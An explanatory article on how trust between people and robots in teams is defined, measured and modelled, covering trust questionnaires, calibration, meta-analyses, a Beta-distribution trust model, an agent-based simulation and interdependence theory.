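# Trust between people and robots in teams, and what deception does to it

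## What does it mean to trust a robot teammate, and how is trust measured?

In a human-robot team, at least one person and one robot work towards a shared goal, and their actions depend on each other. Such robots search damaged buildings, carry parts on factory floors and help to lift patients. Their human partners usually cannot check everything the robot does, so they must decide how much to leave to it. Research on trust in human-robot teams studies how people make that decision, what changes it and how well it fits the robot. The field grew out of the engineering psychology of automation (autopilots, alarms, control rooms) and the study of trust between people at work, and took much of its vocabulary from both. A newer branch examines robots that mislead their partners, for instance by lying or displaying a feeling they do not have.

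Suppose a rescuer is deciding whether to enter a room in a partly collapsed building. A tracked robot has driven through the room and reported it clear of gas, and she has no detector of her own. Trust is her willingness to go in on the strength of that report. The robot's trustworthiness is how far its report deserves that trust, given its sensors, its software and whether it passes on what it detects. Reliance is the act of going in. Trust and reliance can easily differ. She may trust the robot but stay outside because her commander has ordered everyone out, or distrust it but go in because someone inside is shouting for help. Whether she enters is therefore an imperfect measure of her trust.

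### The definition and its three grounds

The usual starting point is a definition from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another". The trusting party accepts this vulnerability because it expects the other to do something important to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other.

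The definition excludes much of what people call trust in everyday speech. An employee who cooperates with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for cheating takes little risk, so her cooperation is no sign of trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees don't want to risk bringing it to him. Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust, which is the willingness to take a risk, from actually taking it, as the rescuer does when she steps through the door.

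They said trustworthiness depends on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular domain, so a robot that maps rooms well may still be poor at detecting gas. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit of its own. Integrity means holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Each can vary independently. In their example, a protégé may be unwise to confide mistakes to a knowledgeable and upright mentor who has no attachment to them, and a kind mentor who does not know the organisation can damage the protégé's career. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which shapes their trust before they know anything about the other party.

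Robotics researchers took up this scheme largely unchanged. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019) adopted both the definition and the three grounds. They kept trust separate from reliance, which they treated as delegating a task that matters to the person delegating it. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, surveyed 33 experiments published between 2018 and the summer of 2019 and found that the most cited definitions came from Lee and See and from Hancock and colleagues. Lee and See describe trust as the attitude that an agent will help with one's goals when one is uncertain and vulnerable. One of the definitions by Hancock and colleagues, however, describes trust as a form of reliance. An experimenter using that definition could easily count the rescuer who ran in because of the shouting as someone who trusted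 the robot.

### Performance trust, moral trust, and whether a machine can have either

The three grounds fall into two groups. Performance trust is confidence that the robot is capable and reliable. Moral trust is confidence that it is honest and acts in the person's interest. Law and Scheutz drew much the same distinction between performance-based and relation-based trust, and their examples show that a robot can earn one without the other. People might give a critical factory job to a robot they trust only for its performance, but keep it in a room away from everyone. A companion robot in a nursing home might win the residents' social trust but still not be given the job of sorting their pills. The rescuer could walk into gas because the sensor had drifted, or because someone had set the robot to understate danger to keep the search on schedule. The harm would be the same, but only the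 second case would give her a reason to doubt the robot's honesty.

Some philosophers would object that moral trust in a machine is a category mistake. In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), Annette Baier argued that trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Kant's neighbours, who set their day by his regular walks, might have been disappointed if he had slept in, but he would not have betrayed them. On this view, people can rely on a robot but not trust it, because it has no goodwill and makes no commitments. The definition by Mayer and colleagues gives the objection some support, since it applies to a party whom the trusting person perceives to act "with volition".

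The word "perceives" also offers a reply, because the condition concerns how the other party appears to the person who trusts, and a person may take a robot to be acting deliberately whether or not it is. The experiments measure people's attitudes, which can be real even if the robot lacks the qualities people attribute to it. But the objection is hard to answer as a claim about the robot itself, because a gas-sensing robot gives no evidence of caring about the rescuer. Its benevolence can then only mean how far its behaviour serves her interests, and the credit or blame for that goes to the people who built and run it.

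Whether people think moral trust can apply to a robot seems to depend a good deal on which robot they are shown. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) tested whether the items in trust questionnaires made sense to respondents. Respondents judged several items, such as "This robot is principled", inapplicable either to robots in general or to the particular robot in question. How often they judged items inapplicable to robots in general changed when the researchers presented a different robot in a different situation.

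### Calibration, overtrust and undertrust

High trust in a robot is not a good result if the robot performs poorly. Trust calibration is the process of bringing a person's trust into line with the robot's actual trustworthiness. De Visser and colleagues represent it as a graph of perceived against actual trustworthiness. With actual trustworthiness on the horizontal axis and perceived trustworthiness on the vertical, the diagonal marks calibrated trust, the area above it marks overtrust (trusting the robot more than it deserves), and the area below it marks undertrust.

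Some invented figures make this concrete. Suppose that the robot's trustworthiness is simply the share of its "clear" reports that are correct.

- Calibrated trust: the robot is right about 80 rooms in 100, and the rescuer believes that it is right about 80.
- Overtrust: it is right about 70, and she believes 95. If she enters 100 rooms on its word, she expects 5 dangerous ones and meets 30.
- Undertrust: it is right about 95, and she believes 60. She re-checks the rooms, expecting to find 40 hazards, and finds 5.

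De Visser and colleagues link overtrust to complacency and misuse, which can lead to the loss of lives and equipment. They link undertrust to wasteful monitoring, unbalanced workloads and unused machines.

A rescuer who has judged the robot exactly right must still decide whether to rely on it, and may find even a 5% chance of lethal gas too high. The graph's axes also need a common unit. Accuracy works for ability, but nobody has an equivalent for honesty or goodwill, and a questionnaire score of 5 out of 7 cannot be compared directly with a hit rate of 80%. Many studies can therefore show that trust went up or down, but far fewer can show that it was too high or too low to begin with.

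### Questionnaires

Most researchers ask people how much they trust the robot. One long-established instrument is the checklist Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. People rate each of its twelve statements from 1 to 7. Several of the statements are about distrust, including one that the system is deceptive.

Kristin Schaefer wrote her Trust Perception Scale-HRI for robots. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time the robot was, for example, reliable. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) contrasts this scale with one for industrial robots, after using both in an experiment. The percentage format elicits a considered judgement of the system's performance, whereas an item from the industrial scale such as "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy" concerns a bodily response during the work. A person could rate the robot as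 reliable 95% of the time and still flinch whenever its arm swings past.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, or MDMT, is the questionnaire that separates performance trust from moral trust most directly. Malle and Ullman (2023) described its development in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*. They first asked people to place 62 words, such as "skilled" and "honest", on a scale between trust in an agent's capacity and trust in it as a person. They expected two dimensions and found four: capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. In a later study, 92 participants sorted 41 terms into between two and six groups and named each group. Both the sorting and the names suggested a fifth dimension, benevolence. The current version has four items for each of the five dimensions, and people can answer "Does Not Fit" to any item. They do so more often for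 simpler robots, especially on the moral items. Without this option, people who found an item meaningless would still have to choose a rating, and a rating in the middle of the scale would be indistinguishable from moderate trust.

The MDMT has five subscales, but it may measure fewer than five kinds of trust. Malle and Ullman acknowledge that scores on the subscales often correlate above 0.50 and that statistical analysis typically finds only two factors. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle (2019) divided 798 participants among 32 conditions, which combined four scenarios, four dimensions of trust and a change in the robot's behaviour for better or worse. Each subscale responded to the change, but the overall pattern fitted two dimensions best, reliable-capable and ethical-sincere. The evidence therefore supports the broad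 division between performance and moral trust reasonably well, but gives much less support to finer claims, such as that an event hurt a robot's perceived sincerity without affecting its perceived ethics.

Some evidence suggests that the division also appears with a physical robot. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), researchers at the University of Southern Denmark had people interact with a humanoid about 32 cm tall that a hidden operator controlled, and gave them the MDMT after each of five stages. After a staged violation of trust, moral trust was significantly lower than at the first stage (p = 0.003), while performance trust did not change significantly (p = 0.07). But technical problems left the researchers with usable data from only 14 of their 24 participants, so they could easily have missed a real fall in performance trust.

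All these questionnaires share the weakness that people fill them in afterwards. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of work, lists recall bias and an imperfect match with what people do among the limits of self-report. A single score at the end of a session can also hide a sharp drop and recovery in trust partway through.

### Behaviour and continuous ratings

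Behavioural measures avoid the problem of memory. Researchers count how often people follow a robot's advice, hand it a task, or step in. In one experiment that Law and Scheutz describe, people cleared a table together with a robot, and the researchers took fewer interruptions as a sign of more trust. In another, participants sat in a simulated self-driving car and could take over the controls at any time. Those who believed that a crash would give them a small electric shock took over more often, although the car drove no differently, and they said they did not trust it. Researchers cannot tell from the number of takeovers whether these participants' trust fell as the stakes rose, or whether the same level of trust was no longer enough once they had something to lose.

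Researchers also measure trust with the trust game, which comes from experimental economics. The participant receives some money and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the partner then decides how much to return. When the partner is a robot, the amount sent is used as a measure of the participant's trust in its fairness, but it also reflects how much the participant enjoys gambling and whether she believes a robot has any use for money. The game is still valuable because behavioural tests of moral trust are scarce. Law and Scheutz found plenty of interest in social questions about trust but a lack of objective measures for answering them.

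Continuous ratings are meant to capture changes in trust as they happen. In research on automated driving, participants may adjust a handset control during the ride, and *Trust in automated vehicles* includes this method in its framework for assessing measures of trust. Repeating a short questionnaire is less demanding, and Malle and Ullman report that a ten-item form of the MDMT works well for this. A handset records the timing of changes well, but a single number cannot distinguish doubt about the robot's competence from doubt about its honesty, and using the handset distracts from the task. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* argues that self-report of any kind is too intrusive for real workplaces. Heart rate, skin conductance and brain recordings need no answers from the participant, but they usually require special hardware, and *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions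 on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) warns that their complex relationship to trust makes them hard to interpret.

### Why reports and behaviour diverge

It matters whether a researcher measures trust or reliance, because reliance also depends on other things, the simplest being the person's confidence in herself. Suppose that people follow a robot whenever they think it is more likely to be right than they are. Two rescuers both believe that the robot is right 80% of the time. One has a detector that she believes is right 90% of the time, so she ignores the robot. The other would be guessing, with a 50% chance of being right, so she follows it. They trust the robot equally but act in opposite ways. Now take two rescuers without detectors, one who believes the robot is right 60% of the time and one who believes it is right 95% of the time. Both follow it, so their behaviour doesn't show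 that one trusts it more. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* raises this second problem with behavioural measures in general, because the same yes-or-no decision can come from someone who thinks highly of the system and from someone who does not.

*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* notes that workload, risk and surroundings also affect whether people use automation. It calls reliance a proxy for trust that generally correlates with it, though the strength of the correlation varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* collects experiments that show this variation. One found a strong relation between people's reported trust and their behavior. In another, people answered comprehension questions with the help of a conversational bot, and their stated trust differed so much from their use of its answers that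 the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

Even two questionnaires can give conflicting results. For *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers recruited 100 people online and told them that their partner was an AI, a robot or a human. The robot had a higher average reliance rate than the human (0.28 against 0.22) and a higher score on the MDMT questionnaire (3.87 against 3.31), but a lower rating on a direct question about trust during the task (3.30 against 3.66). These differences are modest compared with the variation between individuals (the standard deviation for reliance was at least 0.20), so the reversal is only suggestive. Still, a researcher who had used only one of these measures could have reported more or less trust in the robot than in the human, depending on the measure.

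Taking part in an experiment can itself lead people to rely on a robot. In their review *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, Gul, Turner and Fuentes (2025) cite a study in which participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in science. The participants also saw the robot as an extension of the researchers, so their apparent trust in the robot was partly trust in the researchers.

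### What the field has studied, and what carries over to physical robots

Recent reviews show little agreement on how to define or measure trust. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in Human–Robot Interaction (HRI)* (2025) covers 34 articles. Ten of them give no definition of trust, about as many make up their own, and only two explicitly adopt the one by Mayer and colleagues. Researchers used validated instruments in 20.6% of the articles and wrote their own questions in 26.5%. Gul and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on older adults and assistive robots and found validated questionnaires in 24, but several of those questionnaires measure acceptance of technology, with trust as a small part. One of them has 39 items, and its section on trust focuses on whether the respondent would trust the robot if it gave advice. Trust scores from different studies are therefore rarely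 comparable, and a difference between two experiments may come from the questions rather than the robots.

The robots studied vary. Of the 34 articles in the first of these reviews, twelve cover service robots, including social and domestic ones, five cover industrial automation, and four each cover mobile robots and healthcare robots. The word "team" is also used broadly. De Visser and colleagues apply it to any group with at least one human and one robot, software agent or other autonomous system, though they grant that a robot in the strict sense has a body. Researchers have only recently begun to study trust within teams, as opposed to trust in a device that one person operates. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, still call it a novel field, and after three workshops they contribute shared definitions, open challenges and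 guidelines on method.

Much of the evidence on trust in robots comes from people who never interacted with one. In some of the studies that Gul and colleagues reviewed, participants looked at pictures or videos. Most of the research took place in laboratories, often with healthy older people rather than people whose disabilities would make them depend on the robot. The scales used to measure trust have a similar limitation. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) notes that the MDMT's developers tested it online, using sentences that described what a robot had done. The paper also finds this kind of validation in Schaefer's scale, and doubts that it produces a measure that works reliably in actual interaction.

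Trust involves vulnerability, but a person reading about a robot on a screen risks very little. Law and Scheutz observe that someone standing beside a large, heavy machine is physically exposed to it. A vignette can't reproduce that exposure. The direction of some effects will probably carry over, since a robot that gives wrong answers is a worse source of advice in either setting. Screen-based studies are a much less reliable guide to the size of an effect, or to how much trust people need before they will actually put themselves at risk.

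## What raises and lowers trust as people and robots work together?

Experiments on trust differ so much in their robots, tasks and questionnaires that no single one can settle which influences matter most. In a meta-analysis, researchers convert each study's result to a common scale and average them. This can reveal a pattern that small experiments miss, but the faults of those experiments also carry over into the average.

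*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) was one of the first attempts to combine the results of studies on trust in robots. It covered 29 papers from 1996 to 2010, of which ten reported usable correlations and eleven reported usable differences between experimental groups. To qualify, a study had to measure trust as an outcome and have participants watch or interact with a physical or virtual robot.

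### The robot, the person and the surroundings

Hancock and colleagues grouped the possible influences on trust by whether they come from the robot, the person or the surroundings. Robot factors include its performance (reliability, false alarms, failure rate) and its attributes (how close it comes, its personality, how human it looks). Human factors include expertise, workload and how readily the person trusts in general. Factors in the surroundings concern the team and the task.

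The table gives their averages, with the number of studies behind each in brackets. A correlation measures how closely two things rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. The other measure, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups' average trust, in standard deviations.

| Influence on trust | Average correlation | Average difference between groups (*d*) |
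|---|---|---|
| All influences | .26 (10) | .71 (11) |
| Robot, overall | .24 (8) | .67 (8) |
| Robot's performance | .34 (5) | .71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes | .03 (5) | .47 (8) |
| Person | .09 (7) | −.02 (2) |
| Surroundings | .11 (4) | .47 (5) |

Performance has the largest value in both columns. If trust scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of .71 means that the average person in the higher-trust group trusts the robot more than about 76% of the people in the other group. The *d* of .71 comes from only two studies, but their results are close (.71 and .74). It also fits the correlational evidence, since with groups of equal size it corresponds to a correlation of about .33, almost the same as the .34 in the other column.

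The five correlational studies of performance agree much less well. Hancock and colleagues calculated that chance differences between samples account for only about 3% of the variation in the studies' results. The guideline they used for treating a set of studies as consistent is 75%. The average of .34 therefore probably combines some strong correlations with some weak ones, and a designer should not expect the same value with a new robot.

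Correlational studies suggest that a robot's attributes hardly matter to trust, but experiments suggest that they matter a fair amount. The experiments' *d* of .47 corresponds to a correlation of about .23, far above the .03 in the correlational studies. One possible reason is that experimenters testing a robot's appearance or presence build versions that differ obviously, while the robots in correlational studies may differ little.

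There is too little evidence about people to conclude that their characteristics make no difference. The experimental average of −.02 comes from only two studies, with results of +.01 and −.88, so the first must have received nearly all the weight. Hancock and colleagues attributed the weak result at least partly to a lack of data and called for more research on training, workload, personality and attitudes to robots. Culture was another gap and remains one. Of the 34 articles reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (De Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025), 25 came from Western Europe, Northern America or Eastern Asia.

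Hancock and colleagues retell two military accounts that show how a robot's performance can affect trust outside the laboratory. A bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it promotions and Purple Hearts for its work. Soldiers in Iraq never used a combat-support robot called SWORD in the field, although it was fully operational. Malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, so the soldiers did not trust it to be safe.

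### What a correlation of .60 would mean

*Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) updated the meta-analysis. It kept the division into robot, person and context and identified further influences in each. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites this update for correlations with trust of .60 for reliability and .22 for a person's general readiness to trust. Both are much higher than their closest equivalents from 2011, .34 for performance and .09 for all human factors together.

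Some labels in Kalluri's table name specific influences, but the numbers are averages for broader categories. The .60 is the average for everything classed as robot performance, and the .22 is the average for human characteristics in general. Kalluri also uses the .22 for the length of a person's experience with robots, and gives a robot's transparency, warmth and communication the same .45, the average for robot attributes. These averages are reasonable placeholders for a simulation, but they don't measure each influence separately.

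Kalluri also describes the size of the update in two ways, as 69 studies with 7,769 participants and as 142 studies with 7,458. The second pair is the sum of the six categories in the table, where a study that examined two kinds of influence could count twice. The figures are best treated as Kalluri's account of the update until someone reconciles them.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. A correlation of .60 would therefore link 36% of the differences in trust to differences in robot performance. The figure is about 12% for the older estimate of .34, and about 5% for the correlation of .22 for readiness to trust. If both quantities follow bell curves and two participants are drawn at random, the one with the better-performing robot also trusts it more about 70% of the time at .60 and 61% at .34. For readiness to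 trust, the equivalent figure is 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

These correlations depend on how much each quantity varies in the sample, so none of them is a fixed property of people or robots. If a fire service gives identical search robots to 100 rescuers, reliability cannot explain why some rescuers trust the robots more than others do, but the rescuers' own attitudes and experience may explain a great deal. Reliability looks much more important in an experiment that compares a robot that is right 50% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time. If that experiment includes only engineering students, who may have similar attitudes to robots, personality will look less important than it would among the public.

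When experimenters set how often a robot fails and randomly assign participants to different failure rates, a difference in trust is good evidence that the failures caused it. The cause is less clear if participants rate both the robot's reliability and their trust in it, because people who already trust the robot may rate its work more generously.

### A later meta-analysis with a weaker result

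McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled a different set of studies, published between January 2011 and June 2020. Their search returned more than 5,000 records, but only 21 studies met their conditions and reported enough data. On average, the features that experimenters tested raised trust by 0.33 in Hedges' *g*, which is close to Cohen's *d* but corrects for small samples. This is less than half the overall difference in the 2011 analysis.

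McKenna and colleagues arrived at 0.33 after removing four extreme results, two strongly positive and two negative. With those results included, the average was 0.36. Removing them made the studies look much more consistent, but they acknowledge that the practice is controversial. Even after the removal, they estimate that the effect in a comparable new study would probably fall between −0.12 and 0.78. A feature that raised trust in past experiments might therefore do nothing in the next one, or lower trust slightly.

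McKenna and colleagues then grouped the studies by what made the participant vulnerable. The average effect was 0.49 when people depended on a robot whose competence was in doubt. It was 0.26 both when the robot asked for personal information and in games with money at stake, and 0.13 beside a large, heavy robot. They concluded that research should focus on improving performance when users are unsure how reliable a robot is.

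The data support that advice only weakly. The four groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.53), and the last average rests on three results. Many of the experiments in the first group also did not vary the robot's performance. One compared a robot with a tablet computer (0.63), and another a robot that made neutral remarks with one whose remarks expressed vulnerability (0.81). These studies show that a robot's form and manner of speaking can affect trust while its competence is uncertain, whereas the 2011 finding was about reliability.

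### How trust changes from one event to the next

An average effect doesn't show how trust develops during the work. Hancock and colleagues noted that researchers had almost always measured trust by asking people once, after the interaction. But a rescuer who works with a robot all day revises her opinion every time it finds gas, misses it or raises a false alarm. To study these changes, researchers need to measure trust repeatedly and describe how each event affects it.

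Guo and Yang proposed such an account in 2021. Their model takes its name from the Beta distribution, a standard way in statistics to represent uncertainty about a proportion. It keeps two running totals for each person, *a* for favourable experience and *b* for unfavourable experience, and calculates trust as

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a different fixed weight to *b*. The weights can differ between people, so some forgive failures more easily than others. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent what the person believes before the first event, whether from reputation, training or temperament.

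Suppose a rescuer starts with *a* = 6 and *b* = 4. She gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 3.

| Point in the work | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | .600 |
| After five successes | 11 | 4 | .733 |
| After one failure | 11 | 7 | .611 |
| After eight more successes | 19 | 7 | .731 |
| After a ninth success | 20 | 7 | .741 |

One failure wipes out nearly all the trust she gained from five successes, and the robot then needs nine more successes to raise her trust above its earlier peak. The number of successes needed to regain the earlier level is the failure weight divided by the success weight, multiplied by *a*/*b* just before the failure. Here that is 3 × 11/4, or 8.25, which rounds up to nine.

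The formula also shows that trust can recover slowly even when failures and successes carry equal weight. If each were worth 1, the same rescuer would need 2.75 successes, or three in practice, to make up for one failure, because her trust was already high and a high average is easier to lower than to raise. An experimenter who sees trust fall by 10 points after an error and rise by 4 after a success has to allow for this before concluding that people give errors extra weight.

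Some research supports giving failures extra weight. According to Kalluri, the 2021 meta-analysis found that failures lower trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raise it. This also fits older work on trust between people, including Slovic's 1993 principle that trust builds gradually and collapses quickly. With a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, the rescuer would need five successes to recover, which is still more than three but a much milder penalty than in the invented example.

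### Experience, timing and the final level of trust

The size of the totals matters as well as their ratio. A veteran rescuer with *a* = 60 and *b* = 40 has the same trust, .60, as a newcomer with *a* = 6 and *b* = 4, but ten times as much experience. A failure that adds 3 to *b* lowers the newcomer's trust to .46 but the veteran's only to .58. In this model, an early failure immediately lowers trust more than a late one does, if trust was the same beforehand. A veteran who distrusts a robot will also take longer than a newcomer to notice that a software update has fixed it.

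Over a long period, the starting totals lose their influence and trust settles at a level that depends on the robot's reliability and the two weights. The invented rescuer's trust would settle at .75 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and at .44 for one that succeeds 70% of the time. If trust is supposed to equal the chance that the robot is right, someone who counts each failure three times will trust the robot too little, however much experience she gains. That caution may still be sensible when a missed gas leak does far more harm than a needless check.

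The timing of a failure can affect how much a person trusts a robot during the work, even if it doesn't affect her trust at the end. Suppose the newcomer sees ten events, nine of them successes. If the failure comes first, her trust drops to .46 and then climbs to .68. If it comes last, her trust climbs to .79 and then drops to .68. A questionnaire at the end would give the same result in both cases, because the model adds up the same successes and failures. But her average trust over the ten events would be .59 in the first case and .72 in the second, so she might check the robot's work in the first case and neglect to in the second.

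Only ratings taken during the task can detect that difference. They could also show whether the model is wrong about trust at the end of the task. If people who saw a late failure reported less trust at the end than people who saw the same failure early, recent events must count for more than old ones, and two running totals would not be enough. Desai and colleagues studied failures and real-time trust in a 2013 experiment. Kalluri cites it for the claim that operators match their trust to a robot's observed reliability within about 20 interactions, and that how accurately they do so depends on how clear the feedback is. Kalluri doesn't describe the task or say how much people varied, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

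The Beta model can fit many histories of trust ratings even if people don't follow its arithmetic, because it has four adjustable numbers for each person (the two starting totals and the two weights). A more demanding test is to fit those numbers to someone's early ratings, predict the later ones, and compare the predictions with those of a simple alternative, such as assuming that trust doesn't change.

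Even if the model predicted ratings well, it would leave out motive, which is much of what people respond to. A drifting gas sensor and a robot deliberately set to understate danger would both add 3 to *b*, so the model cannot separate performance trust from moral trust. Keeping a separate pair of totals for each kind of trust could help, but someone would still have to decide which events count as evidence of dishonesty.

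The basic version of the model also doesn't account for severity. It gives a report that arrives ten seconds late the same weight as one that sends a person into lethal gas. Researchers could make the weight grow with the harm, but they would then have more numbers to estimate. The model also doesn't record particular events. A person may remember that the robot fails in wet basements and trust it everywhere else, but the model's totals count those failures against the robot in every kind of room. In this respect the totals are less informative than relationship equity, the running balance of good and bad acts that de Visser and colleagues proposed. An apology also changes neither total.

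People also learn about robots from other people. McKenna and colleagues list an experiment in which 100 participants played an economic game and trusted a partner with a good reputation more than one with a bad reputation (0.50). In the Beta model, reputation can affect trust only through the starting totals. Guo, Yang and Shi (2024) modeled teams of several people and several robots, and Kalluri says their model includes both a person's own experience of a robot and experience that reaches her indirectly.

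### A simulation in which the worst robot ends with the most trust

Kalluri used an agent-based simulation to model a whole team instead of one person's opinion. The program gives each simulated individual a set of rules, lets the individuals interact and records what happens, so the results are consequences of those rules. No people took part, and trust in the simulation is a number from 0 to 100 that the program updates.

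Each simulated person has levels of trust and expertise, a propensity to trust, and stress that rises with workload. Each robot has a fixed reliability and settings for transparency, warmth and how often it communicates. People and robots move around a shared space and take on tasks, sometimes together. A person's trust changes when they are near enough to see how a task turns out, and Kalluri set failures to count 1.5 times as much as successes. In the main comparison, five people worked with five robots for 2,000 steps, which represent about 33 hours, and Kalluri ran each scenario 50 times.

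| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at start | Trust at end | Change | Tasks completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 | 50.8% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 | 63.8% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 | 50.9% |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 | 33.4% |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 | 57.0% |

The least reliable robots ended with the highest trust, and the most reliable ended with the lowest. Kalluri reads the first result as dangerous overtrust that survives repeated failures. A simpler explanation is that the least reliable robots started with trust of 70 and the most reliable with 20, and final trust stayed fairly close to its starting level in every scenario (second and third columns). The trust gained during the simulated work was smallest for the least reliable robots and largest for the most reliable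 ones.

When Kalluri varied reliability and kept the other settings at their defaults, more reliable robots received more trust, with a correlation of .59. The surprising order of the five scenarios is therefore due to their different starting points, and is no reason to expect real teams to prefer bad robots. The .59 only weakly confirms the meta-analysis's figure of .60, because Kalluri had used the same meta-analysis to tune the rate at which trust grows. Four of the eight influences that Kalluri compared with the meta-analysis fell within its margins of error.

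Oddly, trust in the unreliable robots still rose by 3 points, although they failed more often than they succeeded and each failure was supposed to affect trust more than each success. In Kalluri's results, the ratio of all trust lost to all trust gained was below 1 at every level of reliability. Kalluri explains this mainly by saying that failures were rare, which may be right for reliable robots. If task outcomes alone moved trust, and a failure lowered it 1.5 times as much as a success raised it, the ratio would be about 0.17 for a robot with 90% reliability, and the simulation gave 0.13. But for a robot with 30% reliability, the ratio would be 3.5, and the simulation gave 0.53.

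When a robot fails 70% of the time, its simulated partners must be gaining trust from something other than success, most likely the robot's messages. In the runs where Kalluri changed one setting at a time, the frequency of communication accounted for 20% of the variation in trust but only about 1% of the variation in task success. A robot that works badly can apparently keep its simulated partners' trust from collapsing by reporting often. Real people might react the same way, or they might come to resent frequent messages from a machine that keeps failing. The simulation cannot show which is true, because its rules already determine how messages affect trust.

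Kalluri also argues that teams can do well with little trust, since the trust recovery scenario had the highest rate of success. The robots in that scenario were more transparent, and Kalluri suggests that people could check their actions directly instead of relying on trust. But these robots were also the most reliable of the five sets, which is enough to explain the higher success rate, since reliability accounted for 93% of the variation in task success in the one-at-a-time runs.

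Whether people in Kalluri's baseline scenario trusted their robots too much or too little depends on the measure of performance used. Kalluri's figures for "calibration error" are close to the difference between the final trust score and the robot's reliability, which treats a trust score of 60 as a belief that the robot succeeds 60% of the time. By that measure, people trusted their robots about 11 points too little, but compared with the share of tasks the team completed successfully, they trusted them about 8 points too much.

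Kalluri recommends using the program to find overtrust and undertrust before a team starts work with real robots. The influence of the starting values is a serious weakness for that purpose. After 33 simulated hours, people's trust in robots with 90% reliability was still only 38 points, which seems inconsistent with the claim Kalluri cites that operators adjust within about 20 interactions. To get a forecast for her own team, a manager would have to measure its members' trust before the robots arrived and find out how quickly that trust changes.

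## How does depending on a robot change the relationship?

The Beta model and Kalluri's simulation describe how a robot's successes and failures change people's trust, but they leave out how much a person needs the robot. A rescuer who can search a building alone if the robot breaks down faces a different decision from one who cannot get past the rubble without it, even if both have watched the same robot succeed and fail equally often.

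Interdependence theory can describe that difference. The social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley set it out in 1959 to explain relationships between people, beginning with pairs. Each partner's results depend partly on what the other does, so each has some power over the other. *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* cites De Jong and colleagues (2016) for the finding that trust improves team performance especially when members depend heavily on each other.

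### The outcome matrix

Interdependence theorists describe a situation with an outcome matrix. It has a row for each thing a person can do, a column for each thing her partner can do, and a payoff in each cell. Suppose the rescuer has two corridors to search. She can take one and send the robot down the other, or search both herself, which is slower. Her payoffs (invented here) are:

| | Robot does its part | Robot fails |
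|---|---|---|
| She relies on the robot | 5 | 0 |
| She does the job alone | 4 | 4 |

If she does the job alone, it makes no difference whether the robot would have done its part, so both cells in that row are 4.

Each payoff depends partly on her own choice, partly on the robot's action and partly on the combination of the two. The four payoffs average 3.25. Relying on the robot averages 2.5 and working alone averages 4, so her choice moves her payoff 0.75 below or above the overall average. Her payoff averages 4.5 when the robot succeeds and 2 when it fails, so the robot's action moves it 1.25 up or down. Adding both effects to the overall average gives 3.75 when she relies on a robot that does its part, but she gets 5. The extra 1.25 comes from the combination of their actions, and interdependence theorists call this part joint control.

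| What happens | Average | Her control | Robot's control | Joint control | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She relies, robot does its part | 3.25 | −0.75 | +1.25 | +1.25 | 5 |
| She relies, robot fails | 3.25 | −0.75 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 0 |
| She works alone, robot does its part | 3.25 | +0.75 | +1.25 | −1.25 | 4 |
| She works alone, robot fails | 3.25 | +0.75 | −1.25 | +1.25 | 4 |

When a person works alone, the robot's control over her payoff and the pair's joint control cancel out, so the robot cannot affect her. When she relies on the robot, the two kinds of control add up, and its actions can change her payoff by 5 points.

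These averages treat the robot's success and failure as equally likely. To decide what to do, she needs the actual probability of success, *p*. Relying gives her 5*p* on average and working alone gives her 4, so relying pays only if 5*p* is greater than 4, which means that *p* must be above 80%. With a robot that succeeds 90% of the time she would average 4.5, and with one that succeeds 70% of the time, 3.5. For other payoffs, the threshold is

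(payoff alone − payoff if the robot fails) / (payoff if it succeeds − payoff if it fails).

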